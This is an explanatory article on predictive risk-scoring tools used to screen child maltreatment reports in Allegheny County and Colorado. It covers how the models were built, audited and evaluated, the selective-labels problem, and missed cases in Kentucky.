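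The LASSO selected variables more systematically than the method behind the first AFST. The developers of that version began with more than 800 variables and dropped any whose link to the outcome fell below a statistical threshold. They then refitted the model on 50 random samples, applied a second threshold, and kept 112. In footnotes they called these thresholds "rather arbitrary", a phrase the ACLU quotes at the start of its audit. The LASSO removed the need for such thresholds, but people still chose the 451 candidate variables and the measure to optimise.

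Neither method shows what causes removal. When two variables carry much the same information, the model may keep one and drop the other, so a variable's absence doesn't mean it is irrelevant. Vaithianathan and colleagues cautioned that even researchers cannot interpret the list or its weights that way.

### Decision trees, and a leak between siblings

The developers also tried two methods based on decision trees, which sort children by a series of yes-or-no splits. A random forest grows many trees on random samples of the data and averages their predictions. XGBoost adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the remaining errors. On the held-back rows, the LASSO, a forest of 500 trees and an XGBoost model of 1,000 trees all had an AUC of about 76 percent, against 64 percent for ordinary logistic regression. Among children who scored 20, the share who entered foster care was also about the same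 with all three.

The models were similarly accurate, so the county chose the LASSO for other reasons. Its list of weights is easier to install and debug than hundreds of linked trees. The LASSO also performed most evenly by race. Black children it flagged as high-risk were 3.10 times as likely to enter foster care as Black children it did not flag, compared with 3.20 times for other children. The two ratios were 2.72 and 3.30 for the random forest, and 2.54 and 3.33 for XGBoost.

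The random forest had seemed far better in a 2017 test, when its AUC for removal was 88 percent, against 77 percent for the existing model. The developers recommended adding a flag generated by the forest. They later acknowledged a flaw in how they had divided the first AFST's data: one sibling could be in the training data and another in the test data. Siblings share parents, an address and most of their recorded history, and tree-based models are good at memorising such details. For the second AFST, the developers kept all the children on a report together in either the training or the test data, and the forest's lead shrank to less than half a percentage point. The variables had changed too, but the separation of siblings in the earlier data is the most likely explanation for the forest's larger lead.

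Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues (2019) report in *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* that XGBoost, a tree method, had the highest AUC of their three methods and the highest recall among the riskiest tenth of children. They still used the LASSO because it was easier to deploy and interpret.

### Whether to include the allegation

The first AFST did not use the caller's allegations. Screeners already concentrate on the current complaint, and the developers wanted the score to add the long-run risk in the family's history. They included the allegations in the second version. Screeners had long relied on them as a main basis for their decisions, and the developers thought that leaving them out might have made the score less credible to screeners.

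The second AFST represents the allegation as 14 category variables, each either 1 or 0, so a call about a child who goes to school in dirty clothes and a call about a toddler alone in the street may both be recorded only as neglect. Including the categories also makes the score harder to combine with a screener's own judgment. A screener alarmed by the allegation can't tell how much of a high score comes from that same allegation, and may count it twice.

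Colorado's models leave out the allegation, partly for a technical reason. To protect privacy, the trial county in *Better Together?* computes its scores on state servers, which never receive the text of a new call. The county would have to solve that problem before a model could use callers' words. *Better Together?* used a language model that converts passages into numbers so that software can compare their meaning. It applied the model to notes that screening teams wrote during their discussions, to study how seeing a score changed what they talked about. It had no transcripts of the calls.

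Omitting the allegation keeps the score separate from the complaint. Before introducing the tool in Douglas County, the developers ran practice sessions on past reports. Staff agreed that the score helped them look beyond the details of the allegation and consider the family's history. This was only an impression from practice, but it is the effect the developers of the first AFST had hoped for.

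### Colorado's records

Allegheny is unusual in having jail, probation, behavioural health and child protection records in one data warehouse. The Douglas County developers had records from only two state systems, one for child protection and one for public benefits. They used 221,519 child-report rows from the Denver area and Larimer County, from January 2015 to September 2016. They generated 501 variables and removed the 41 that concerned race.

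Of the remaining 460, 218 describe participation in public benefit programmes, including payments and sanctions. Another 155 cover earlier child protection contact, 51 cover ages and gender, 26 describe who is on the report, and 10 concern open court or child protection cases. Colorado uses benefits data, which Allegheny dropped. The ACLU notes that the state's benefits database has had systematic errors for decades.

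Benefits records make up the largest group, but they may not contribute most to the score. In the trial county, whose model draws on similar records, the developers found that most of the predictive power came from past child protection contact. About 71 percent of children in that trial had some family history with the agency. For the other 29 percent, the score depended on little more than ages, household details and limited social services records, so a low score may only mean that the agency knows little about the family.

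That model nevertheless ranked children slightly better than Allegheny's. *Better Together?* notes that it had fewer kinds of records but a much larger training set, about 500,000 rows from across the state. This is some evidence that a useful model doesn't need every record a government holds. FREOPP's *Recognize* (2026) leans toward using more records. It lists signs from behavioural health, Medicaid, schools and the police among the patterns that staff can miss without decision tools, and points out that reviews of serious incidents often find earlier contact with the system. But those reviews start from a child who came to harm, so they can't show how many families with the same history never harmed a child.

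The score also depends on linking each person to the right records. Douglas County's systems link a person on a new report to past records only if the first name, last name, date of birth and Social Security number all match exactly. If the date of birth is missing, the model may receive only part of that person's history. The developers compared the county's method with a more flexible one on 8,117 people and found that the county's method already worked very well. The county adopted some extra rules they suggested. Because the state links records overnight, a score is not available until the day after the call, which is too late for emergencies.

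Records can also change after developers build a model. Allegheny's developers dropped most behavioural health diagnosis variables from the second AFST because the county had changed how it classified those diagnoses. To detect such changes, Douglas County's software tracks each variable's 100-day average and alerts staff if it stays unusually high or low for 30 days. This check would miss some errors, such as a swap of the codes for men and women in a database where half the people are men. The average would stay the same, but the model would score everyone incorrectly.

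### From a probability to a number from 1 to 20

Screeners see a score from 1 to 20 instead of the predicted probability. The developers rank the children in past data by predicted probability and divide them into 20 equal groups. Children in the lowest 5 percent get a score of 1, and those in the highest 5 percent get a 20. A new child gets the score of the group whose range includes the child's probability.

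A score's meaning therefore depends on the comparison group. In 2021, a 20 in Allegheny meant that a child's probability would have been in the top 5 percent of the test data from 2010 to 2014. Douglas County's thresholds come from the whole Denver area, and more of the county's children get low scores because its families are typically lower-risk.

The predicted risk also rises unevenly with the score. In the county studied in *Better Together?*, the predicted probability of removal was under 0.5 percent at a score of 1, 14 percent at 15 and 48 percent at 20. The screen also showed this probability, but the teams seem to have discussed only the score.

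Screeners also don't learn why a score is high. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with a Colorado county whose model had 461 variables. Its screening teams spent five to ten minutes on a case, much of it weighing the factors that made abuse more or less likely. The model combined many such factors into a single number but didn't show the teams what they were.

### One score for the whole household

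The model scores each child separately, but the decision to investigate covers the household. In Allegheny, screeners see only the highest score among the children on the report, or a label that depends on it. Colorado's screen lists every child's score and displays the highest most prominently.

There are good reasons for a household score. An investigator visits the whole family, and even before Allegheny had the tool, it required staff to assess every child on a report. Its staff told the developers that the choice of which child to record as the "victim" was somewhat arbitrary. A household with more children is also more likely to have at least one in danger.

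The 1 to 20 scale is based on individual children, but each household gets the highest score among its children, so households tend to score higher. Scores of 18 to 20 cover 15 percent of children, while 24 percent of Allegheny's reports met the high-risk rule (a score above 17 and a child aged 16 or younger).

The gap is about what one would expect, because siblings' scores are evidently similar but not identical. If the scores were unrelated, the chance that at least one of *n* children fell in the top 15 percent would be 1 − 0.85ⁿ. Reports in the *Better Together?* county listed 2.24 children on average, which would give about 31 percent, or slightly less allowing for differences in family size. If siblings always had the same score, the figure would be about 15 percent. Assuming that Allegheny's families are of similar size, its 24 percent lies between the two, even with the age condition,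 which can only lower it.

The ACLU gives the example of a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15 who score 5, 10 and 18 respectively. The caller is worried about the five-year-old, but the screener sees a high-risk label for the family and isn't told that it comes from the eldest child's score. The county could keep a household score and partly avoid this problem by ranking households against one another, so that a score of 20 meant the top 5 percent of households.

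### What the 2023 audit found

*The Devil is in the Details*, an audit that the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group published in June 2023, first challenges the household rule. It argues that choices developers treat as technical are really policy decisions. The county gave the auditors the weights for several versions of the model, three months of live data from early 2021, and records without names that had about 800 variables and were similar to those used to build the second AFST. Most of their analysis concerns the version in use in July 2021, a light update of the second AFST. By the time they published, the county had moved to a third version, for which they had neither the training data nor the live data.

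When the auditors scored each child individually, similar shares of Black and other children received each score, except at 1 and 20. Under the household rule, 33 percent of Black households met the high-risk rule, compared with 20 percent of other households. The auditors counted a household as Black if any member was recorded as Black, so larger households were more likely to be counted as Black. Household size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Black households had higher scores on average than other households of the same size.

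The auditors then tested the tool under six combinations of scoring method and outcome. They used the children's own scores, the household's highest score, the alleged victim's score or the risk label, and counted removals either for the individual child or for any child on the report. The tool often looked best when they measured it as the developers usually had, one child at a time. On the measures closest to how screeners use it, it sometimes had a lower AUC, more false positives and larger racial gaps. The criticism is fair but incomplete, because the developers had also published results for whole reports when they compared the LASSO with other models.

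Next the auditors retrained the model without some of the data. The AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737 when they removed juvenile probation records, and by the same amount when they instead removed variables recording whether someone had *ever* been in a system. Removing behavioural health data made little difference, and removing all three together lowered the AUC by less than 0.01. The two drops of 0.002 are much smaller than the margin of error the developers had reported for the second AFST's AUC, about 0.012 either way. Without juvenile probation records, the share of families with such records who were labelled high-risk would also have fallen by more than 10 percent.

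These results support the auditors' main point, because accuracy can't justify including a type of record if a model is equally accurate without it. But they also suggest that removing the records would change less than critics might hope, because the remaining variables hold much of the same information. On reports listing five or more people, the model would have recommended investigating 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of others, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. Without the "ever" variables, the gap was 15.6 points.

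The behavioural health variables could have a large effect on an individual family's score. The auditors found several pairs of people whose variables were identical except for whether the alleged perpetrator had a behavioural health record. Those with the record scored between 0 and 3 points higher. A three-point increase could move a household from 15 to 18, which is in the high-risk group. The comparison doesn't measure how often this happens. The records come from public agencies, so a parent who pays for private therapy probably won't appear in them. The second version of the model left out specific diagnoses, but the third included them again. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) lists behavioural health among the sources in use that April, along with court, jail, probation, birth and child protection records.

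The auditors' third complaint was about records that a family can never change. Sixty-five percent of Black households and 40 percent of others had at least one member who had ever been in the county jail. For juvenile probation, the figures were 27 and 9 percent. The jail variable does not distinguish a conviction from a charge that did not lead to one. Many of the child protection variables, by contrast, cover only the previous 548 days. The same complaint applies to the 20 birth-record variables, which the auditors did not count among the "ever" group. A mother who left school early and later earned a degree will still be recorded as having no diploma when her child was born.

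The auditors asked the county for comment on January 23 and February 22, 2023, and had received none by publication. ACLU of Florida says that the tool's designers did not respond either. In its *Ethical Analysis* (2019), a response to a review it had commissioned, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services had agreed that choosing anything other than "the most accurate risk prediction measure" would raise serious ethical problems. The retraining results weaken that argument because simpler models were about as accurate.

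The developers' stronger argument is that screeners could already look up these records before the tool existed but used them inconsistently. They might count a father's recent time in the criminal justice system against one family and overlook the same thing in another. If the model left out jail records, screeners could still use or ignore them as before. This is a reason to treat the records consistently, but it doesn't settle whether an old jail stay should count, or how much.

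## How accuracy is measured, and what it leaves out

The ACLU's auditors and the AFST's developers both reported the tool's accuracy as an AUC, and the published figures for Allegheny and Colorado are mostly close to 0.76. An AUC of 0.76 doesn't mean that the score is right about 76 children in 100, and it isn't enough on its own to work out how many flagged children will enter foster care. Allegheny's developers calculated the AUC only for children whom screeners had chosen to investigate, although screeners see the score before they make that choice.

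### Four measures

Each measure compares the scores a model gave to past reports with what happened to the children afterwards. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen child who entered foster care had a higher score than a randomly chosen child who did not. With *n*₁ children who entered foster care and *n*₀ who did not, it is

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{n_1n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\ \sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i=s_j]\Big)$$

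where *s* is the score, *y* is 1 for a child who entered foster care and 0 for one who did not, and **1**[·] is 1 when the statement in brackets is true. Suppose two children who entered foster care had predicted probabilities of 40 and 15 percent, and three who stayed at home had 30, 10 and 5 percent. That makes six pairs. The 40 beats all three of the others and the 15 beats two, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order counts, so halving every probability would leave the AUC unchanged.

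Precision and recall require a cut-off that divides children into flagged and not flagged. Using the four outcomes in the table of mistakes above (true and false positives, true and false negatives),

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad \text{false positive rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

Precision is the share of flagged children who enter foster care. Recall is the share of children entering foster care whom the model flagged. The false positive rate is the share of children staying at home whom the model flagged.

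Calibration concerns the probabilities themselves. A model is well calibrated if

$$P(Y=1\mid \hat p=p)=p$$

for every predicted probability *p*, so that of 100 children with a predicted risk of 14 percent, about 14 enter foster care. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. If 10 percent of children enter foster care and a model assigns 10 percent to every child, its calibration is perfect and its AUC is 0.5.

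### What an AUC of 0.76 means for 1,000 children

The numbers in this table are an illustration and do not come from any county. Suppose an agency investigates 1,000 children and 100 of them later enter foster care. If the scores of those 100 and of the other 900 follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUC of 0.76 means that the children who enter foster care score, on average, one standard deviation higher than the rest.

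| Children flagged | Enter foster care | Do not | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 percent (50) | 20 | 30 | 80 | 40% | 20% |
| Top 10 percent (100) | 33 | 67 | 67 | 33% | 33% |
| Top 20 percent (200) | 51 | 149 | 49 | 26% | 51% |

Flagging 50 children at random would catch about five of the 100. The model catches 20, about four times as many, but it misses the other 80, and most of the children it flags stay at home. Flagging more children catches more of the 100, but precision falls because the extra children have lower scores.

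The share of all decisions that are correct is a poor measure here. A model that flagged nobody would be correct for 900 of the 1,000 children, while one that flagged the 20 percent with the highest scores would be correct for only 802.

Precision also depends on how common the outcome is, which the AUC does not reflect. If only 20 of the 1,000 children entered foster care and the scores separated them from the other children equally well, the top 5 percent would contain five of them and 45 others. The AUC would still be 0.76, but precision would be 10 percent instead of 40.

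For the second AFST, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services published precision and recall for whole reports, using the held-back test data. The high-risk rule flagged 23.8 percent of investigated reports. A child entered foster care within two years in 47.6 percent of the flagged reports (precision), and the rule flagged 53.7 percent of all reports with that outcome (recall). For every 1,000 investigated reports, the rule flagged about 238, of which 113 led to a removal and 125 did not. Another 98 reports that it did not flag also led to a removal.

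These results look better than the illustration partly because a prediction of foster care counts as correct if any child on the report enters it. That happened in about 21 percent of the reports, compared with 13 percent of screened-in children in the county's earlier figures. The rule for low-risk reports flagged 4.1 percent of reports, and a child entered foster care in 7.6 percent of those, or about three in every 1,000 reports overall.

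### Why the first AFST's AUC was too high

In 2017 the developers reported an AUC of 76.9 to 78.3 percent for the first AFST's removal model. In 2018 Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, some of whom were on the development team, reported two mistakes in the test behind those figures (*A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*).

The developers had held back a random 30 percent of the records for testing, which split some siblings between the training and test data. Siblings' outcomes are highly correlated, so the training data in effect included the answer for many of the children in the test data. The developers had also chosen the model's variables using all the records, before setting the test records aside. A chance pattern in the test records could therefore lead them to include a variable, and then make the model look accurate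 on those same records.

Chouldechova and colleagues (2018) write that a child with several reports could also appear on both sides of the split, but the county's 2019 methodology says that no child did. A random split of records would put many such children on both sides, so the 2018 account seems more likely to be correct. Both accounts identify siblings as the main problem.

For the corrected test, Chouldechova and colleagues kept any child or report from appearing in both the training and test data. They then built a copy of the AFST, using only the training data to choose its variables. The copy's AUC was 0.74, 0.03 or 0.04 below the original figure. The correction didn't change the model that screeners were using, and the researchers write that finding the mistakes earlier would not have affected that model's introduction.

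In the same test, with the top 25 percent of children flagged, the copy had a recall of 54 percent and a false positive rate of 20 percent. XGBoost, with an AUC of 0.80, had a recall of 61 percent and a false positive rate of 19 percent. The 0.06 difference in AUC therefore meant catching seven more of every 100 children who entered foster care and wrongly flagging one fewer of every 100 who did not. If 13 percent of children enter foster care, precision would be about 29 percent for the copy and 32 percent for XGBoost.

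That advantage had disappeared by the time the county chose the second AFST, whose LASSO model had an AUC of 75.97 percent, about the same as XGBoost's. The LASSO model's AUC was about two percentage points higher than the corrected copy's, but the two tests used different variables.

Colorado's model also has an AUC of 0.76. *Better Together?* describes this as slightly better than Allegheny's, but it uses a figure of 0.72 from an internal Allegheny report. Allegheny's published AUC is 0.7597, about the same as Colorado's.

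### The probabilities on the Colorado screen

The screen in the Colorado trial showed probabilities of removal of up to 48 percent, for a score of 20. But only 2 percent of the 4,681 children entered foster care during the trial.

The share of children who entered foster care is lower than the displayed probabilities would suggest. About 1,320 of the children, or 28 percent, had scores between 16 and 20. Even if each of them had only the 14 percent probability displayed for a score of 15, and the other children had no risk at all, 3.9 percent of all the children would be expected to enter foster care. The expected figure would be somewhat lower if the 1,320 includes children placed in that range only because of a sibling's score.

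The short follow-up explains part of the gap. The displayed probability covers two years, but the trial lasted 17 months and children joined throughout, so a child first reported halfway through had less than nine months in which a removal could count. Follow-up length probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because in the western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, fewer than 2 percent of children were removed even within 720 days.

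Another possible reason is drift, meaning that the relationship between the records and the outcome has changed since the developers fitted the model. The Colorado model's training data came from 2010 to 2014, and the trial began in November 2020. Caseworkers and judges may have become less willing to remove children in the meantime. The pandemic had also changed who made reports, although the number of reports had returned to at least 80 percent of its usual level.

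Third, the probability may apply only to investigated children. If the developers fitted the model only to those children, as in Allegheny, the screen would show the risk of removal after an investigation. Teams in the trial investigated only about 30 percent of reports. Comparing predicted and actual removals at each score after a full two years, separately for investigated children, would help show how much each explanation matters.

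A gap like this affects calibration more than ranking. If every child's risk fell by the same proportion, their order and the AUC would stay the same. In the trial's control group, whose scores the teams never saw, children with higher scores had more removals. Using the score to compare two families would therefore not badly mislead a team, but taking the 48 percent literally probably would.

### Children whose outcome nobody sees

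An agency can learn whether there were grounds for removing a child only by investigating. When a screener closes a report without an investigation, the record usually shows no removal, but that doesn't mean the child was safe. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which cases have a usable label. Of the 76,964 records that Chouldechova and colleagues worked with, 30,461 were for screened-out children, and the developers used none of these to fit or test the removal model.

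Leaving out the reports that screeners close can bias the model's estimates, because screeners don't close reports at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 children have identical records. Screeners send the 40 whose callers describe something alarming to investigators, and 12 of them enter foster care. If investigators had also visited the other 60, three more would have entered foster care, so the risk for a child with these records, if investigated, is 15 percent. But the model is fitted only to the 40, so it estimates the risk at 30 percent.

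The model estimates P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1), where *X* is the child's record and *D* = 1 means that screeners investigated. To help with a new call, it should estimate P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the risk if every child with that record were investigated. The two are equal only if screeners' decisions don't depend on anything outside *X* that affects the outcome. This is unlikely, because the first AFST contained nothing about the current call and the second has only broad categories of allegation.

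Researchers studying bail decisions can sometimes get around the problem because courts assign cases to judges roughly at random. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would have detained, so researchers can see how such defendants behave after release. Chouldechova and colleagues explain that this method doesn't work for Allegheny because screeners and supervisors work in the same place and influence one another's decisions.

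The paper includes a partial check. Many screened-out children are soon reported again, and some of those reports lead to an investigation. In a preliminary analysis, the models still performed well on the children who were investigated. This is encouraging, but it provides no evidence about children who were never reported again, or whose later reports screeners also chose not to investigate. The paper says that considerably more work is needed.

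Hospital records avoid part of the problem because they don't depend on an investigation. *Better Together?* combined six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment into a "harm index". Among control-group children whose reports the teams had closed, those with a score of 20 were almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average on this index. So the score contains information about children whom screeners turn away, at least about harm that leads to a hospital visit.

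### Risk if investigated, risk if left alone, and observed risk

Selective labels would be a simpler problem if an investigation only revealed what was already happening in a family. But it can also change what happens, for example by getting a parent into drug treatment. A child therefore has more than one risk, and a model can estimate any of them:

- **Risk if investigated**, P(*Y*¹ = 1 | *x*), where *Y*¹ is the outcome that would follow an investigation of a child with record *x*.
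- **Risk if left alone**, P(*Y*⁰ = 1 | *x*), where *Y*⁰ is the outcome that would follow if the screener closed the report.
- **Observed risk**, P(*Y* = 1 | *x*), which is how often the outcome occurred under the decisions that screeners actually made.

If *π* is the share of such children whom screeners investigate, and if screeners don't select them in ways related to the outcome, then

$$\text{observed risk}=\pi\times(\text{risk if investigated})+(1-\pi)\times(\text{risk if left alone})$$

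The next table uses invented numbers for three kinds of family, with a re-report within six months as the outcome.

| Family | Share investigated | Risk if left alone | Risk if investigated | Observed risk | Reduction from a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby, parent with a drug problem | 90% | 40% | 10% | 13% | 30 points |
| Toddler, mother with untreated depression | 10% | 25% | 5% | 23% | 20 points |
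| Teenager in constant conflict with a parent | 50% | 30% | 28% | 29% | 2 points |

The baby has the highest risk of another report if no one investigates but the lowest observed risk, because screeners nearly always send an investigator and the visit usually leads to treatment. A model fitted to observed outcomes would give the baby the lowest score of the three. If screeners trusted that score and stopped investigating such families, 40 percent of them would be reported again instead of 13 percent.

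A model that predicts risk if a family is investigated would rank the teenager first, although a visit does almost nothing for that family. To prevent as many re-reports as possible, an agency would visit the baby first, then the toddler, then the teenager. None of the three risks gives that order, and ranking by the risk if left alone puts the teenager ahead of the toddler.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) estimates the risk that a child will be removed from home if a report is investigated. The argument for this choice is that an investigator who finds grounds for removal has probably found serious danger, and that the danger was there before the visit. Developers could not simply predict removal without an investigation instead, because it happens so rarely that the estimated risk would be close to zero for nearly every child.

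To estimate a child's risk if the county doesn't investigate, developers need an outcome that can follow either screening decision, such as another report. The first version of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) predicted re-reports, but the second does not. The county therefore had to choose between a more serious outcome that it could observe only after an investigation and a less serious one that it could observe either way.

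### Testing a model against what would have happened

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, used more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny's hotline to predict whether a child would be reported again within six months if the call were not investigated. They compared an "observational" model, fitted to all the calls, with a "counterfactual" model, fitted only to calls that screeners had closed without an investigation.

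The usual test compares both models' predictions with what actually happened. But when a visit prevents a re-report, this test counts the counterfactual model's high prediction as an error, even though that model predicts what would happen without a visit. Testing only on reports closed without an investigation avoids this problem but leaves out investigated families, who tend to have more history with the agency.

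Coston and colleagues instead estimate what would have happened to every child if left alone. They use one model to estimate the chance *π̂* that screeners investigate a child, and another to estimate the child's risk *ŝ*₀ if left alone. For each child they then calculate

$$\phi_i=\frac{1-T_i}{1-\hat\pi(x_i)}\big(Y_i-\hat s_0(x_i)\big)+\hat s_0(x_i)$$

where *T* is 1 if screeners investigated and 0 if they closed the report. For an investigated child the first term is zero, and the value is just the model's estimate. For a child whose report they closed, the first term corrects the estimate towards what really happened, and the correction is larger if screeners rarely close such reports.

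For example, ten similar children each have an estimated 30 percent risk of a re-report and a 60 percent chance of investigation. Screeners investigate six, and each of those children gets a value of 0.3. They close the reports on the other four, two of whom have a re-report. Those two get 2.05 each, and the other two get −0.45 each. Values outside the range 0 to 1 can't be read as an individual child's risk, but the average over all ten is 0.5, which is the re-report rate among the four whose reports were closed. The method has corrected the model's estimate of 30 percent, which was too low, for the whole group.

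Precision and recall then use *φ* in place of recorded outcomes. Precision is the average of *φ* among flagged children, and recall is the sum of *φ* among flagged children divided by the sum among all children. The method is called "doubly robust" because, given enough data, the averages are close to the true values if either of the two models is correct.

The researchers first tried the method on 100,000 simulated cases, for which they knew the outcome both with and without an intervention. An intervention cut each case's risk by 90 percent. The outcome would have occurred in 40 percent of cases without any intervention, but it occurred in only 17 percent because many cases received one. The observational model scored better on the usual test, but the counterfactual model was better when judged against the known outcomes. The doubly robust estimates came closest to those outcomes.

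As in the earlier results, the observational model looked better in Allegheny when evaluated on recorded outcomes. But when evaluated with doubly robust estimates, the counterfactual model ranked children better and was well calibrated, while the observational model underestimated risk.

Coston and colleagues also tested how well the two models, which were built to predict re-reports, predicted foster care placement. The observational model had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, and the counterfactual model had an AUC of 0.62. If the county had investigated the half of calls that each model ranked highest, the observational model would have missed nearly 50 percent of the children later placed in foster care, and the counterfactual model would have missed 27 percent.

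Choosing half the calls at random would also catch about 50 percent, so the observational model was no better than chance for this purpose. The counterfactual model's 0.62 is still well below the AFST's 0.76, but the AFST was built to predict placement. The check also assumes that caseworkers and courts generally placed the right children, which critics of the AFST dispute.

The method depends on three assumptions. Investigating one family must not affect another family's outcome, and every kind of report must have some chance of being closed. The data must also include everything that influences both the screener's decision and the outcome, which is the hardest assumption to defend. The researchers had the allegation types and the screeners' own ratings of risk and danger, far more than the first AFST used. But if a caller's hesitation makes a screener suspicious and nobody writes it down,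 the third assumption fails, and no test on past data can detect this.

The AFST differs somewhat from the observational model in this comparison. It uses data only on investigated children, so it doesn't mix outcomes that followed a visit with outcomes that followed none. It therefore avoids the error that gave the baby a low observed risk, but its data contain no information about what would happen to a family that nobody visits.

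### Using screeners' agreement to fill the gaps

Methods like this need every kind of report to have some chance of either decision. If screeners always close a certain kind of report, there are no removals or findings to learn from. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* uses that consistency in the mixed label described earlier, which takes the screeners' decision where they reliably agree and the recorded outcome elsewhere.

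Only one worker decides each call, so the researchers can't directly measure agreement between workers. Instead, they fit a model to predict the screening decision and look for reports where the model gives one decision a probability of at least 95 percent. To check that a prediction doesn't depend on one or two workers, they estimate how it would change if one worker's past decisions counted slightly more.

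The researchers tested the mixed label on 46,544 Allegheny calls from 2010 to 2014. Because outcomes were missing for screened-out children, they ranked the investigated children and measured precision among the highest-scoring ones instead of using the AUC. A model trained only on removals was good at finding children who were later removed, but it ranked many children with substantiated allegations, or whose families received services, too low. A model trained only on screeners' decisions had the opposite strengths. The mixed label considerably improved precision for substantiation and services while roughly matching the removal model's precision for removal.

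The researchers tested the method on emergency department records with 20 simulated triage staff, so they knew which patients needed priority. A model trained on the recorded outcome had an AUC of 0.796. With the mixed label this rose to about 0.86, even when all the staff were poor at judging one type of patient. When half the staff turned away every woman, the method raised the AUC slightly, from 0.795 to 0.816. When all of them did, the AUC fell to 0.602.

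The Allegheny test can't show which of these situations applies there, because it measured precision only for children whom screeners had investigated. It didn't test whether screeners are right about the reports they always close, and they may be wrong about some of them. Chouldechova and colleagues report that reviews of critical incidents in Allegheny found many families whom screeners had turned away several times. Each decision was defensible on its own, but the full history showed that the agency should have become involved. If screeners consistently close reports like these, the method would train the model to give them low scores.

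### What would remain if the prediction were perfect

Better data and methods could bring a model closer to predicting removal correctly for every child. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a thought experiment, the "oracle test", to separate objections about accuracy from other objections. They imagine an oracle that always knows whether a child will enter foster care, so its AUC, precision and recall are all perfect. Objections that still apply to the oracle are about something other than accuracy.

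Even a score that predicted removal from home perfectly would have limits. Removal might match serious maltreatment more closely for some groups of children than for others. The score would not show why a child will be removed, which a caseworker might need to know, or whether help could prevent the removal. Screeners also have reasons to send an investigator that are unrelated to removal. For example, a visit might get a family the treatment, childcare or safer home it needs.

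*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* describes how, if screeners relied on predictions of whether a child will be removed from home, the agency could end up investigating mostly families whose children it was going to remove. Children who could have stayed safely at home with some help would be less likely to get a visit, and families would have more reason to see any visit as a threat.

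## What a missed child costs and what a needless investigation costs

When screeners close a report about a child in danger, the harm may continue until someone calls again. Sending an investigator to a home where nothing is wrong burdens the family. Agencies know far more about missed children than about needless investigations, because states such as Kentucky and Pennsylvania review deaths and near-deaths case by case. Those reviews don't cover visits that found nothing.

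### Children whom screeners turned away

In late 2022 a caller told Kentucky's child protection agency that a Louisville girl had a history of infections and was not getting proper baths. The agency screened the report out. On November 27, 2023, first responders found the girl, eight years old and weighing 22 pounds, in bed and near death from neglect, according to Ladd (2026), in *Kentucky officials missed chances to help a Louisville girl*.

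The *2025 Annual Report* of Kentucky's Child Fatality and Near Fatality External Review Panel describes a girl who weighed as much as the average child of 17 months. The panel reviews deaths and near-deaths that may have resulted from abuse or neglect. The girl had complex medical needs and had missed several appointments, and no medical provider had seen her for 18 months. The panel called the closed report about her a missed opportunity, and it also faulted the medical services for having no way to follow up a patient who stopped coming. A risk score might not have helped her, because the variables published for the second version of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) and for Douglas County's model include nothing about missed medical appointments.

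The panel reviewed 248 cases from the year to June 2024, including 72 deaths. In 156 of the 248 cases (63 percent), the agency already had some history with the family. In 63 cases, the panel found that screeners had closed a report on questionable grounds. It was also concerned that screeners sometimes closed reports from the agency's own caseworkers about families those caseworkers were already working with.

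Dozens of Kentucky children with earlier screened-out reports die or nearly die every year, according to *Kentucky kids are dying even after officials learn they’re at risk* (Ladd, 2026). *Kentucky Child Welfare Screen-Outs Leave Kids at Risk, Records Show* (The Louisville Focal, 2026) gives counts of 33 in 2021, 74 in 2022, 61 in 2023 and 79 in 2024. Governor Andy Beshear responded to the reporting by asking for money to hire more social workers and for a review of the whole system (The Louisville Focal, *Beshear Calls Child Abuse Deaths a 'Tragedy'*, 2026).

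On October 8, 2026, weeks before these stories, the Kentucky Legislative Research Commission issued a memorandum, *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*. It describes an agency that sorts calls with an SDM checklist, not a predictive risk model, so Kentucky's record shows how many children an agency can miss without a risk score. The memorandum lists three common criticisms of the process: the screening criteria are narrower than the law, the agency doesn't link repeated reports about a family, and its screening fails to distinguish neglect from poverty. A risk score would help most with repeated reports, since it counts them automatically, but it could worsen the confusion of neglect with poverty.

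According to the memorandum, as reported by The Louisville Focal, the agency investigated 58,778 reports in 2025 and did not investigate more than 61,000. Of those not investigated, 33,827 did not meet the criteria and the agency marked 27,695 as needing resources, so it sometimes saw a need for help even when it did not investigate. According to CWLA's *Kentucky 2026* (2026), the state accepted 44,353 of 91,234 reports in 2024, or 48.6 percent, slightly above the national share of 47.1 percent.

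Workload may be part of the explanation. In 2016 the review panel warned that screening out reports might also be a way to keep caseloads down. Under state law, a social worker should have no more than 25 cases, but in June 2026 the average was 30.

Evidence from California covers a broader group than children who died. *Better Together?* reports that most children whom the state's investigators confirmed as victims for the first time between 2014 and 2019 had already been the subject of a report that nobody investigated. This finding is the best evidence that missed children are common, and the paper treats it as a sign that agencies are sending investigators to the wrong families.

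But the finding comes from looking back at the earlier reports of confirmed victims, so it doesn't give the chance that a closed report concerns a child in danger, which is what a screener needs to know. Re-reports are so common that many victims would have an earlier closed report even if screeners had judged every call correctly at the time. A family's situation can also get worse between calls, and an investigator who had visited after the earlier call might have found nothing.

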